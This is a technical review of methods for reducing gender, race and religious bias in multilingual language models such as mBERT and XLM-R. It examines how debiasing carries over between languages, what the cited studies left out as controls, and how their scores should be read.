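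An improvement on one kind of test doesn't guarantee an improvement on the other. When Lauscher and colleagues applied ADELE to English BERT, the average bias in its predictions fell from 1.33 to 0.39. But the effect size for its word vectors went from 0.79 to −0.98, so by that measure the model had overcorrected and ended up further from neutral. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also notes that models that look unbiased in explicit tests can still have biased associations. We therefore can't tell from the XWEAT scores whether mBERT's predictions in Russian or Turkish became less stereotyped.

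The effect of ADELE can also fade with further training. Lauscher and colleagues took the debiased English BERT and trained all its weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After 25,000 examples, much of the debiasing was gone. They then kept the debiasing adapters fixed and trained only a second set of adapters for the task. Their test used pairs like "A woman bought a car" and "A physician bought a car", where neither sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Ordinary BERT gave the right answer for 1% of the pairs, ADELE with full training for 13%, and ADELE with separate task adapters for 56%. Accuracy on the task was about three points lower with separate adapters. They didn't repeat this with mBERT, so we don't know how long its debiasing would last in German.

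### A new output layer on an old encoder

Ahn and Oh thought mBERT might be less biased simply because it is multilingual. Which countries are disliked varies by language, so training on all the languages together could even out the bias. They compared mBERT with a BERT model for each language, using their Categorical Bias score, in which 0 means that descriptions like "enemy" affect all country names equally. They also trained the models further on ordinary text and, for the single-language models only, on CDA text. Arabic and Greek were added later, with uncorrected test sentences from Google Translate.

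| Language | BERT | BERT, ordinary text | BERT, CDA text | mBERT | mBERT, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| German | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Spanish | 12.4 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Turkish | 8.3 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| Korean | 15.3 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 392.9 | 261.2 |
| Chinese | 65.4 | 44.4 | 41.0 | 208.3 | 21.7 |
| Arabic | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 85.4 | 28.7 |
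| Greek | 16.1 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 1,006.5 | 339.6 |

Unmodified mBERT scored lower than the single-language model in English, German and Spanish, and higher in the other languages. Ahn and Oh attribute this to mBERT's weakness in languages with little training text. The Korean and Turkish Wikipedias are about 3% of the size of the English one. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the result for Chinese, which has plenty of text.

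For the further training, Ahn and Oh kept all the encoder's layers fixed and trained only the output layer, for two passes through the text. The text was in the language of the test and included Korean film reviews, UN documents and subtitles. They describe this set-up for the study as a whole and don't restate it for mBERT, so there is a small chance that mBERT's training differed. The Chinese score fell after training on Chinese text, so the drop isn't cross-lingual transfer.

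It also means that mBERT's vectors did not change. Although the Chinese score fell by 90%, XWEAT would have shown no change, and a classifier built on those vectors would be no fairer.

None of the text was counterfactual, and nothing in the procedure targeted stereotypes. The most likely explanation for the fall is that the output layer became better at predicting country names in Chinese. The original score of 208.3, like the Korean score, was too high to be a plausible measure of hostility. Erratic probabilities for names the model could hardly predict would explain both the high score and its fall.

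### The missing control

In Korean BERT, CDA lowered the score from 15.3 to 7.5, but the control, ordinary text, lowered it to 7.0, so swapping the country names achieved nothing extra. If Ahn and Oh had reported only the CDA scores, CDA would seem to have removed half the bias. Across the eight languages, CDA did better than ordinary text in four and worse in four, and the difference was large only in Spanish.

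Ahn and Oh's other method also needs this comparison. They rotated the vectors of each single-language model to line up with those of English BERT, which had the lowest bias score, and then retrained the output layer. The Korean score fell from 15.3 to 5.6. They also tried a random alignment, which should not reduce bias, and the score still fell to 6.1. About 86% of the total reduction came from ordinary training, another 9% from the random alignment, and the remaining 5% from the method itself. In Chinese, the random alignment lowered the score slightly more than the real one.

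This means that a lower score after fine-tuning is weak evidence of debiasing unless the same training on unaltered text lowers the score by less. CDA may still be useful, because with the encoder fixed it could only change how the output layer used the existing vectors, whereas ADELE's adapters change the vectors themselves.

ADELE has no such control on mBERT. Adding one would have been easy: half of the training text was the original sentences, so the researchers could have trained identical adapters on that half for the same number of steps. If the German bias had then stayed near 1.10, that would mean the swapped words caused the fall to 0.67, whereas a drop to 0.70 would mean they contributed almost nothing.

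I'd guess it falls somewhere in between, but closer to the first case. mBERT had already been trained on Wikipedia, so more Wikipedia text should change it less than film reviews changed Ahn and Oh's output layers. BEC-Pro scores also don't have the absurd scale of the Categorical Bias scores.

### Is training on many languages a form of debiasing?

Ahn and Oh's comparison can't settle this, because mBERT and the single-language models also differ in their training text and vocabularies. Another multilingual model gave different results. Ahn and Oh call it XLM but describe it as based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, which would fit XLM-R. It scored 8.95 in English, 11 times English BERT's score, and was also more biased than the single-language models in German, Korean and Turkish. In Chinese it scored only 12.4.

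Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, ran a fairer comparison. They trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text, some in only one of English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese or Hebrew and others in all five. One of the five-language models had no more text in total than a single-language model. They then trained each model to tell positive text from negative and measured how much its answers varied between groups, using sentences like "Everyone hates Jewish women" and "Everyone hates Hispanic women". Multilingual pretraining had no consistent effect on bias, but using several languages in the sentiment training tended to increase it.

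The best evidence in favour comes from Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* They trained five single-language models and one multilingual model, each on 52 billion tokens. The models were text generators much larger than mBERT, with about 2.6 billion parameters. They conclude that multilingual training "effectively mitigates bias". They also cite Levy and colleagues as finding that multilingual pretraining typically reduces bias, but that study doesn't report this.

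Besides CrowS-Pairs, they used BBQ, a set of questions about short stories involving two people from different groups. In half of the questions, the story doesn't contain the answer, and the right response is that nobody can tell. They also used Belebele, a reading test unrelated to bias. The table shows each single-language score followed by the multilingual model's score in the same language.

| Language | CrowS-Pairs (%) | BBQ, answer not given (% right) | BBQ, answer given (% right) | Belebele (% right) |
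|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.9 → 48.4 | 7.3 → 25.0 | 48.7 → 43.4 | 31.7 → 27.0 |
| German | 58.6 → 50.9 | 4.4 → 27.9 | 49.3 → 40.7 | 35.3 → 27.8 |
| French | 60.6 → 48.3 | 6.0 → 28.5 | 48.8 → 41.2 | 35.1 → 30.0 |
| Spanish | 63.5 → 50.1 | 6.2 → 21.6 | 47.3 → 43.4 | 35.2 → 27.8 |
| Italian | 57.8 → 42.9 | 5.5 → 23.8 | 47.5 → 43.7 | 33.3 → 27.2 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25 |

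All 20 scores moved towards what random guessing would give. Nie and colleagues think the multilingual model is more cautious, and so more likely to answer that it doesn't know. That may be part of the reason, but the model was also trained on only a fifth as much text in each language as its single-language counterpart, and it barely beats chance on Belebele. A model that understands less will often look fairer on these tests. The CrowS-Pairs averages also hide some large biases. In Italian, the multilingual model was 23 points below neutral on religion and 20 points above it on sexual orientation.

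Later work gives little reason to rely on multilingual training. In their survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), Gamboa, Feng and Lee conclude that multilingual models show the same social bias as models for English. *EuroGEST* (2025) tested 24 multilingual models in 30 languages and found that gender stereotyping increased with model size.

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) scored ten open models on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. In English, the three multilingual models averaged 0.527 and the four English-focused models averaged 0.539. This gap is small, the models differ in many other ways, and just rewording the English test sentences typically shifted a model's average by 0.008.

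All ten models scored closer to neutral on average in the other seven languages than in English, but Kumar warns against treating this as lower bias. A model's score on an English sentence correlated only weakly with its score on the translation (0.23, against 0.48 for a reworded English version), and scores on individual sentences were about as far from neutral as in English. The averages may have fallen because the preferences varied more in direction and cancelled out. Ahn and Oh hoped that mixing languages would balance out their prejudices, but such cancellation could improve a multilingual model's average without weakening any of its stereotypes.

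## English debiasing of both models tested in six Indian languages

The 2021 studies debiased mBERT but not XLM-R. In 2023, Vashishtha and colleagues at Microsoft Research India debiased both models with the same method. They measured gender bias in English, Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi. Debiasing in English lowered both models' English bias scores by similar amounts. Across the six Indian languages, it slightly lowered XLM-R's average score and slightly raised mBERT's.

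### Twenty thousand sentences about India

The recipe was CDA, adapted so that the training text would have something to do with India:

1. The researchers selected 20,000 sentences from English Wikipedia that contain words connected with India, such as foods, places, languages and religions. They took these words from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge.
2. They started with the 193 gendered word pairs from Lauscher and colleagues and added pairs of Indian first names. A program matched men's names with women's names by spelling, preferring pairs that differ by the fewest letters. (Deepak and Deepika, for example, are two edits apart.)
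3. A program swapped the paired words and names to make the counterfactual copies.
4. Machine translation turned the English text into the six Indian languages.
5. The models resumed hidden-word training on some mixture of these texts.

Translating after the swap avoids ungrammatical sentences, but it can undo the swap. Bengali uses the same pronouns for men and women, so "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" can come out as the same Bengali sentence, which leaves CDA with nothing to balance. Names and words like "actress" keep their gender more reliably. In Hindi the verb often shows the person's gender, but the translation program has to produce the right form. *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (2026) reports that translation preserves gender bias only partially. Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may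 have made their training text unreliable, especially in languages with fewer resources.

They scored the models with Multilingual DisCo, which checks whether a model's predictions differ after men's and women's names (0 means no detectable bias and 1 is the maximum). To find names in each language, they collected typical surnames from Wikipedia, looked these up in public lists of Indian people's names and kept the first names. This gave them 164 name pairs for Hindi, 51 for Gujarati, 50 for Punjabi, 49 for Marathi, 33 for Bengali and 19 for Tamil. The native speakers who corrected the test sentences were all male colleagues in their mid-twenties, which isn't ideal for a test of gender bias, although they mostly checked grammar and meaning.

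### Five mixtures of training text

English-only training is the zero-shot test. For "target language only", the researchers trained a separate model for each language, so the Hindi score comes from a model trained on Hindi. They did the same for "English and target language". For the last two mixtures, with six and seven languages, they trained one model per mixture. Self-Debias, in the last two columns, is a prompting method.

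XLM-R Base scored as follows:

| Language tested | No debiasing | English only | Target language only | English and target language | Six Indian languages | All seven languages | Self-Debias, English prompt | Self-Debias, translated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 | – | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Hindi | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
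| Punjabi | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Bengali | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Tamil | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gujarati | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Marathi | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Average without English | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

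And these are the scores for mBERT:

| Language tested | No debiasing | English only | Target language only | English and target language | Six Indian languages | All seven languages | Self-Debias, English prompt | Self-Debias, translated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.68 | – | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
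| Punjabi | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Bengali | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tamil | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gujarati | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Marathi | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Average without English | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

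### What English-only training changed

English-only training worked about equally well in English for both models, lowering the score by 0.17 in XLM-R and 0.20 in mBERT. In the Indian languages, XLM-R's average score fell by 0.04, about a quarter of its fall in English. Punjabi improved most, from 0.92 to 0.83. Hindi didn't change, although XLM-R's original training data contained 25 times as much Hindi as Punjabi, so the amount of text evidently wasn't the only factor in transfer.

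mBERT's average rose from 0.81 to 0.83. Its score got worse in five of the six languages, most of all in Tamil (by 0.06) and Marathi (by 0.04), and improved only in Gujarati.

English-only debiasing lowered the average score for the other languages in XLM-R but raised it in mBERT. In IndicBERT, a small model for Indian languages and English, the average stayed at 0.83, and even the English score stayed at 0.70. These differences are easy to miss when reading the study. Its main text discusses XLM-R and IndicBERT and reports that English-only training brings "some reduction in biases". The mBERT scores are in an appendix, and the main text describes them as similar. They are similar in that training on English plus the target language gives the lowest average or close to it, but not in the effect of English-only training.

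The changes are small, and the spread between languages gives a rough idea of whether they could be chance:

standard error of the average change = standard deviation of the six changes / √6

The standard error of the average change is 0.012 for XLM-R and 0.015 for mBERT, so XLM-R's average fall is about three and a half standard errors and mBERT's average rise is only about one. This calculation treats the six languages as independent, which is too generous because all six scores come from the same trained model. Still, it suggests that XLM-R's improvement is probably more than noise between languages, and that mBERT's result is better described as no transfer than as harm. Leaving out Tamil, which has 19 name pairs, halves mBERT's rise to 0.008 and hardly affects XLM-R's fall.

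After English debiasing, mBERT still had a slightly lower average in the Indian languages than XLM-R, at 0.83 against 0.85, because it started lower. This may not count in its favour, since a model with a weak command of Marathi might score low for that reason alone. Vashishtha and colleagues report no test of how well either model predicted ordinary text before or after debiasing.

### Adding text in the target language

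With English and target-language text together, both models reached an average of 0.78. XLM-R started from a much higher average and improved in all six languages, by between 0.06 (Bengali) and 0.17 (Marathi). mBERT improved in four languages and got worse in Tamil and Marathi, and its average fell by only 0.03.

In XLM-R, the effects of English and target-language text seem to reinforce each other. Either alone lowered the average by 0.04, but together they lowered it by 0.11. mBERT is less consistent. Its Hindi score fell from 0.87 to 0.76 with Hindi text, but only to 0.84 when the training also included English.

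Training on the six Indian languages together gave XLM-R its lowest average, 0.77. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that languages from similar cultures help each other to reduce bias. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence because the six-language mixture had six times as much text as a single language, and more text alone could explain the improvement from 0.85 to 0.77. The mixture also always included the target language. A direct test would be to train on five of the languages and measure the bias in the sixth. In mBERT, adding the other Indian languages didn't help on average, since the score was 0.80 both with the target language alone and with all six.

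The oddest results are for Marathi, where mBERT had its lowest initial score, 0.71. Every form of debiasing raised that score, and debiasing with all seven languages raised it to 0.92. The study doesn't explain the increase, which isn't visible in the averages.

Training on the six Indian languages also tests whether debiasing transfers in the other direction, into English. XLM-R's English score fell from 0.78 to 0.73, which suggests some transfer. mBERT's score stayed at 0.88, but this is weak evidence against transfer, because it also stayed at 0.88 when English text was added to the training mixture. Adding English text lowered XLM-R's score only slightly further, to 0.72.

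### Fifty thousand steps against one pass

The likeliest reason is the length of the training. The English-only models trained for 50,000 steps, with 32 examples per step. All the others made a single pass through their text, because there was less of it in the other languages. If each of the 20,000 sentences produced one counterfactual copy and counted as one example, a single pass through one language would be

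(20,000 × 2) / 32 = 1,250 steps

That is a fortieth of the English-only training. The six-language mixture would get 7,500 steps. The exact ratios are uncertain because the study doesn't say clearly whether the English-only models repeated the same 20,000 sentences or used more of Wikipedia, or how much English went into the mixtures.

For XLM-R, this imbalance strengthens the case for target-language text, because about 1,250 steps in the target language did as much as 50,000 steps in English. For mBERT, the imbalance makes the English-only result harder to interpret, because 50,000 steps of English text might disturb what the model has learned about Tamil even without swapped words. Testing after 1,250 steps of English training as well would have shown whether the bias in Tamil rose with longer training.

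The study also has no control model given the same training on unswapped text, which Lauscher and colleagues' work on mBERT lacked too. This control matters at least as much here, because all the training sentences are about India and the test uses Indian names. Even without swapping, training on sentences about Indian people could change what the models predict after those names.

### The same names in training and testing

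Indian names appear in both the training swaps and the test, and Vashishtha and colleagues don't mention keeping the two sets apart. An earlier experiment shows why this could matter. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced DisCo and tested CDA on the large English BERT. They swapped only names starting with A to M, then tested those names separately from names starting with N to Z. Their scores count the gendered predictions per template, so they can exceed 1.

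| Swap during training | Names A–M (swapped) | Names N–Z (not swapped) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| For a name of the opposite gender | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| For a name of the same gender | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| For a name of random gender | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Opposite-gender swaps, the kind Vashishtha and colleagues used, lowered the score by a third for names in the training swaps and by only 8% for other names. Same-gender swaps lowered the score for the swapped names just as much, even though replacing one woman's name with another does nothing to break a link between women and cooking. Part of the fall in a DisCo score may therefore come from the model losing information about particular names, without any change in how it treats men and women.

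The added name pairs probably caused the fall for XLM-R and mBERT, rather than the swapping of words like "he" and "actress". When Webster and colleagues swapped only such words, the large BERT's score for phrases like "the poetess" dropped from 1.0 to 0.1, but its score for names only dropped from 3.4 to 3.1.

Differences in how names are written could make transfer look worse than it is. The English training text has the names in Latin letters, while the Hindi test has them in Devanagari script. Translated training text can contain the same names in the same script as the test, so some of the advantage of target-language text may come from training on those names. Using different names for training and testing would solve most of this problem. It is also unclear which names the English test used, because Vashishtha and colleagues list name pairs only for the Indian languages.

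Webster and colleagues also checked for false positives by dividing their names into random groups instead of men and women. The score dropped to 0.0 or 0.1, so their original results were almost entirely due to gender. Vashishtha and colleagues don't report such a check. They mention only the usual cutoff of p = 0.05, whereas Webster and colleagues used a stricter one because DisCo runs so many tests. At 0.05, about one in 20 predictions unrelated to gender will look gendered by chance. It's therefore hard to know what score an unbiased model would get, particularly with 19 Tamil names.

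Gendered grammar probably isn't the main reason for the high scores. Bengali verbs and pronouns don't mark gender, yet before debiasing both models had their highest score, or close to it, in Bengali.

The study uses a version of DisCo from *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021). That paper compared many bias measures and found that the results depend heavily on the choice of templates and words, so a different set of test sentences might have given different results.

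### No repeated runs

Vashishtha and colleagues report no repeated runs, random seeds or margins of error. Each number in the tables appears to come from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the scores would change if the training were repeated.

Experiments on English BERT suggest that chance can greatly affect the results. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between each model's guesses about whom a pronoun refers to and the share of women in different jobs ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. After 50,000 steps of CDA, the range was 0.0 to 0.4, and the average had fallen from 0.42 to 0.26. Most of the models improved, but by very different amounts.

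That was a different test, and some of the variation came from the classifier trained on top of each model. Even so, comparing one copy of mBERT with one copy of XLM-R can only show how those copies responded to debiasing, not that the two designs respond differently. This is less of a problem for a developer who plans to download those exact copies, and repeating the debiasing five times with different seeds would be enough to check the result.

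### Self-Debias and a second test

Self-Debias works without changing the model's weights. It adds the sentence "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" before the input and identifies predictions that become more likely. It then suppresses those predictions when the model processes the original input. In both models, this raised the average bias in the Indian languages, slightly in XLM-R (from 0.89 to 0.90 or 0.91) and a lot in mBERT (from 0.81 to 0.88 or 0.91). Translating the prompt into the target language helped mBERT a little but not XLM-R. Self-Debias had done well in earlier English tests, and Vashishtha and colleagues found that it also reduced bias in most of the single-language models they tried. They leave the reason for its failure in multilingual models to future work.

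They also scored XLM-R with MBE, which compares the likelihoods of male and female sentences, in eight languages with more resources, including German, Arabic and Japanese. Self-Debias tended to increase bias there too. English-only CDA did better in most of the languages, but not in Spanish or Japanese. This gives some support for transfer in XLM-R, using a test that doesn't depend on Indian names. They didn't report MBE scores for mBERT, so the test can't confirm the difference between the models.

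### Later work on the same languages

Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *MAFIA*, tested both models again in Hindi, Tamil, Marathi and Gujarati. Two of them had worked on the 2023 study. They trained debiasing adapters on English text and combined them in a model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. Their main score multiplies accuracy by fairness:

useful fairness = accuracy × (1 − average gap between groups)

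Accuracy here is the correlation with human ratings, and the gap is how much the rating changes when a sentence mentions a different group. The score rose in all four languages for both models. In Hindi, it went from 0.52 to 0.62 for mBERT and from 0.20 to 0.48 for XLM-R.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean less bias. On this task in English, XLM-R's score rose from 0.18 to 0.57 because its accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.72, even though its gender gap grew from 0.11 to 0.46. mBERT's gender gap shrank from 0.12 to 0.09, while its accuracy barely changed (0.80 to 0.78). Jain and colleagues give only the combined score for the Indian languages, so the gains there could come mostly from accuracy.

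Zhou and Lu report that English debiasing transfers effectively to other languages, but they didn't test any of these six. Research on Indian languages has also shifted to models that generate text. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) covers ten South Asian languages, including all six from the 2023 study. It examines stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies and values that a multilingual model generated about people who differed in religion, gender, marital status and whether they had children.

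## The same three methods applied to mBERT and to XLM-R

Vashishtha and colleagues debiased both models, but with only one kind of fine-tuning. Two other studies tested more methods, though each debiased only one model. Reusens and colleagues (2023) used mBERT, and Zhou and Lu (2025) used XLM-R Base. Both studies tested CDA, dropout debiasing and a third method, SentenceDebias, and both took much of their set-up from the English experiments of Meade and colleagues.

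CDA on English text lowered XLM-R's bias score in all five languages tested but moved mBERT further from neutral in three of four. This contrast is much weaker than it looks, because the two studies measured bias in different ways and in mostly different languages.

### SentenceDebias, step by step

SentenceDebias is a projection method, so it doesn't fine-tune the model. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, introduced it for English models. Training a model like BERT takes hundreds of machines several weeks, and they wanted a method that didn't require starting again each time somebody discovers a new bias. It works as follows:

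1. The researchers choose sets of words that differ only in the group they refer to, such as man/woman for gender or synagogue/church/mosque for religion.
2. A program collects real sentences that contain these words and swaps them, as in CDA. "The doctor went to his home" gets a partner with "her".
3. The model turns both sentences into vectors.
4. The program subtracts the average of the two vectors from each of them. Whatever the sentences have in common cancels out, and the difference that the swap makes remains.
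5. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the direction v (a vector of length 1) along which these differences are largest across all the pairs.
6. From then on, the program removes this direction from every vector h that the model produces:

h − (h · v) v

Suppose vectors had two numbers instead of 768, and the male and female doctor sentences had the vectors (1.6, 2.8) and (0.4, 1.2). Their average is (1, 2), and they differ from it by (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). If the other pairs differ along the same direction, v is (0.6, 0.8). The male vector has 1.6 × 0.6 + 2.8 × 0.8 = 3.2 units along v, and subtracting 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The female vector has 1.2 units along v, and subtracting 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) also leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The two sentences now have the same vector, so a model that uses only these vectors can't distinguish "his" from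 "her". With real sentences the match is only approximate.

CDA and SentenceDebias therefore start from the same kind of sentence pairs. CDA trains the model on them, while SentenceDebias uses them only to find v and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the mBERT and XLM-R studies, the subtraction happens in the last layer of vectors, just before the output layer predicts the hidden words.

(Step 4 follows the description by Zhou and Lu. The formula in the original paper subtracts the average of all the male sentences from each male one, and likewise for the female ones. That would remove the very difference the method needs, so it is probably a slip.)

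The method also removes gender from sentences where it belongs, such as "she gave birth to me". Liang and colleagues knew of no practical way to exclude such sentences. After debiasing, English BERT's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell from 92.7% to 89.1%. Liang and colleagues also had to find a new direction each time they fine-tuned the model for another task.

Debiasing worked better with more varied sentences. The average bias in BERT's sentence vectors fell from 0.354 to 0.256 with text from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the TV series *Friends* and spoken reviews, but only to 0.298 with simple templates like "This is a man". The two multilingual studies used only Wikipedia text.

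### mBERT in sixteen combinations

Reusens and colleagues used English, French, German and Dutch as both source and target languages, which gave them 16 combinations to test. They trained the CDA and dropout models three times each with different random seeds and averaged the results. They translated the English word lists and asked native speakers to add pairs that English lacks.

The scores below are average distances from the neutral CrowS-Pairs score of 50%, with English as the source language.

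| Target language | No debiasing | CDA | Dropout debiasing | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.11 | 13.43 | 8.70 | 7.78 |
| French | 11.11 | 12.6 | 9.44 | 10.00 |
| German | 9.33 | 10.75 | 9.75 | 6.57 |
| Dutch | 17.66 | 16.84 | 17.40 | 15.14 |

All three methods made English worse, and CDA more than doubled the distance there. Of the other three languages, CDA improved only Dutch, by 5%. SentenceDebias improved French by 10%, German by 30% and Dutch by 14%.

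Across all 16 combinations, SentenceDebias cut the average distance by 13% and dropout debiasing cut it by 10%, while CDA left it almost unchanged (up 0.2%). Two other projection methods, INLP and DensRay, cut it by 1% and 7%, though DensRay addressed only gender.

These averages include English as a target, where mBERT had no clear bias to remove. Without English, the reductions are 18% for SentenceDebias, 18% for dropout and 10% for CDA, so SentenceDebias no longer leads and CDA no longer looks useless.

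The averages also include the four combinations in which the source and target are the same language. In the 12 that involve transfer, SentenceDebias cut the distance by 15%, compared with 8% when it used the target language. Dropout cut it by 10% in both cases. On this evidence, a method can work in another language without working well in the language used for debiasing, which is odd and needs explaining.

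Dropout also beat CDA in 13 of the 16 combinations, although only CDA swaps words. If the swaps were what reduced the bias, CDA should have done better than dropout. Ahn and Oh's results with ordinary text likewise suggested that the swaps weren't responsible. This study again lacks a control with ordinary text and ordinary dropout, so we can't tell whether the extra dropout reduced the bias either.

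### A religion score of 75%

Reusens and colleagues explain much of this with overcorrection, which is a particular risk when a model's score is already close to 50%. Debiasing in the target language has the strongest effect, so it overshoots more often, while the weaker effect of debiasing in another language can leave the score closer to 50%. That would explain why SentenceDebias did better across languages than within the same language.

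Debiasing sometimes clearly overcorrected. Dropout debiasing in Dutch lowered mBERT's French race score from 59.17% to 41.11%. The distance from 50% barely changed (9.2 points before and 8.9 after), but the model went from preferring the stereotyped sentences to preferring their opposites. SentenceDebias in Dutch lowered the Dutch gender score from 56.32% to 47.05%.

But overcorrection doesn't explain the worst result in the study, the effect of English CDA on English. Here are the raw scores:

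| Kind of bias | No debiasing | After CDA in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 49.17% | 50.83% |
| Race | 44.17% | 39.72% |
| Religion | 60.00% | 75.28% |

The race score was already below 50% and fell further, which fits. But the religion score rose by 15 points, so the model preferred religious stereotypes far more often. That rise accounts for about three quarters of the increase in distance and is plainly a failure to debias.

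The reason is unclear. CDA in French and German also raised the English religion score, to 66.94% and 68.33%, while CDA in Dutch lowered it to 57.50%. Dropout debiasing on English Wikipedia left it at 60.83%, so the swapped words are a more likely cause than the extra training. Yet Meade and colleagues used the same English word swaps on English BERT, and its religion score fell slightly, from 62.86% to 60.00%. Errors are easy to make when swapping words between three religions, but they should have affected both models.

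English CDA also raised the French gender score from 50.83% to 59.72%, meaning that gender stereotyping in French got stronger even though the training did not use French.

For German, it isn't certain that CDA did harm. The average German scores went from 60.90% to 53.29% for gender, from 57.07% to 51.51% for race and from 59.17% to 66.39% for religion. Their average distance from 50% fell from 9.0 to 7.1, whereas the published distance rose from 9.33 to 10.75. The results probably differ because the published figures seem to take the distances before averaging, whereas averaging the scores first lets runs above and below 50% cancel out. If so, part of the published increase in German is variation between runs and samples.

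### Where the bias was large to begin with

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, reused these test sentences for a newer model. To get around the problem, they suggested looking only at scores that show significant bias before debiasing. They calculated that with 40 pairs, a score must exceed 62.5% to be significant. Only three of mBERT's 12 starting scores (three kinds of bias in four languages) do. The threshold is a little strict for mBERT's scores, which are averages over three samples, but it identifies the cases where there was clearly bias to remove.

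The table shows what happened to those three when the debiasing was in another language, averaged over the three possible source languages.

| Score | No debiasing | CDA | Dropout debiasing | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, religion | 71.7% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 68.3% |
| Dutch, religion | 80.8% | 76.9% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Dutch, race | 65.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 64.7% |

Some transfer is visible here. Dropout was the most effective method, with an average fall of 5.4 points, compared with 2.8 for CDA and 2.3 for SentenceDebias. Even after dropout, mBERT preferred the stereotyped sentence in about three quarters of the Dutch religion pairs.

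SentenceDebias's good average comes mostly from gender. The German gender score fell from 60.90% to 51.71% when the source was English, to 50.85% with French and to 53.38% with Dutch. Gender directions estimated separately from three languages had nearly the same effect on German, which is the best evidence for transfer in the study. The race scores hardly changed. In German, the race score started at 57.07% and ended between 57.05% and 59.59%.

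Meade and colleagues saw the same pattern in English BERT. SentenceDebias lowered its gender score from 57.25% to 52.29%, but its race score rose from 62.33% to 62.72% and its religion score from 62.86% to 63.81%. So SentenceDebias's weakness on race and religion has little to do with transfer between languages. A single direction may reasonably summarize the difference between "he" and "she", but the race list replaces "black" with "caucasian" or "asian" and "africa" with "america" or "china", and it's hard to see why all those differences would lie along one direction.

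### Choosing a source language

English is the usual source language, but in mBERT it was the worst one for both fine-tuning methods. This table shows the change in the average distance over all four target languages, calculated from the published scores:

| Source language | CDA | Dropout debiasing | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +21% | +2% | −11% |
| French | −1% | −12% | −9% |
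| German | −5% | −14% | −23% |
| Dutch | −15% | −18% | −10% |

Dutch was the best source language for CDA and dropout. Reusens and colleagues note that mBERT had less training text in Dutch than in the other three languages. They think the extra training lets the model become familiar with Dutch and learn unbiased associations at the same time. They recommend fine-tuning on the language with the fewest resources.

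This isn't the whole explanation, because Dutch itself should then have improved the most. With Dutch as the source, the Dutch distance fell by 17% (CDA) and 18% (dropout), but the German distance fell by 35% and 42%. The similarity of the two languages alone doesn't account for the larger drop in German, because training on German reduced the Dutch distance by only 3% and 6%.

The amount of text may matter as well. A tenth of the English Wikipedia is several times as large as a tenth of the Dutch one. If the training used all of that text, mBERT got far more extra training in English, which could have done more harm. The study doesn't give the number of steps per language. The quality of the word lists is a less likely reason, because dropout debiasing uses no list and Dutch had the best results with that method too.

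It's also doubtful whether Dutch was a better source language than French or German. After dropout debiasing, the average distance was 9.1 points with Dutch as the source, 9.6 with German, 9.7 with French and 11.3 with English. The first three are too close to rank on samples of this size, and with only four languages, the one with the least text has a one-in-four chance of coming first by luck. The evidence that English was the worst source is stronger.

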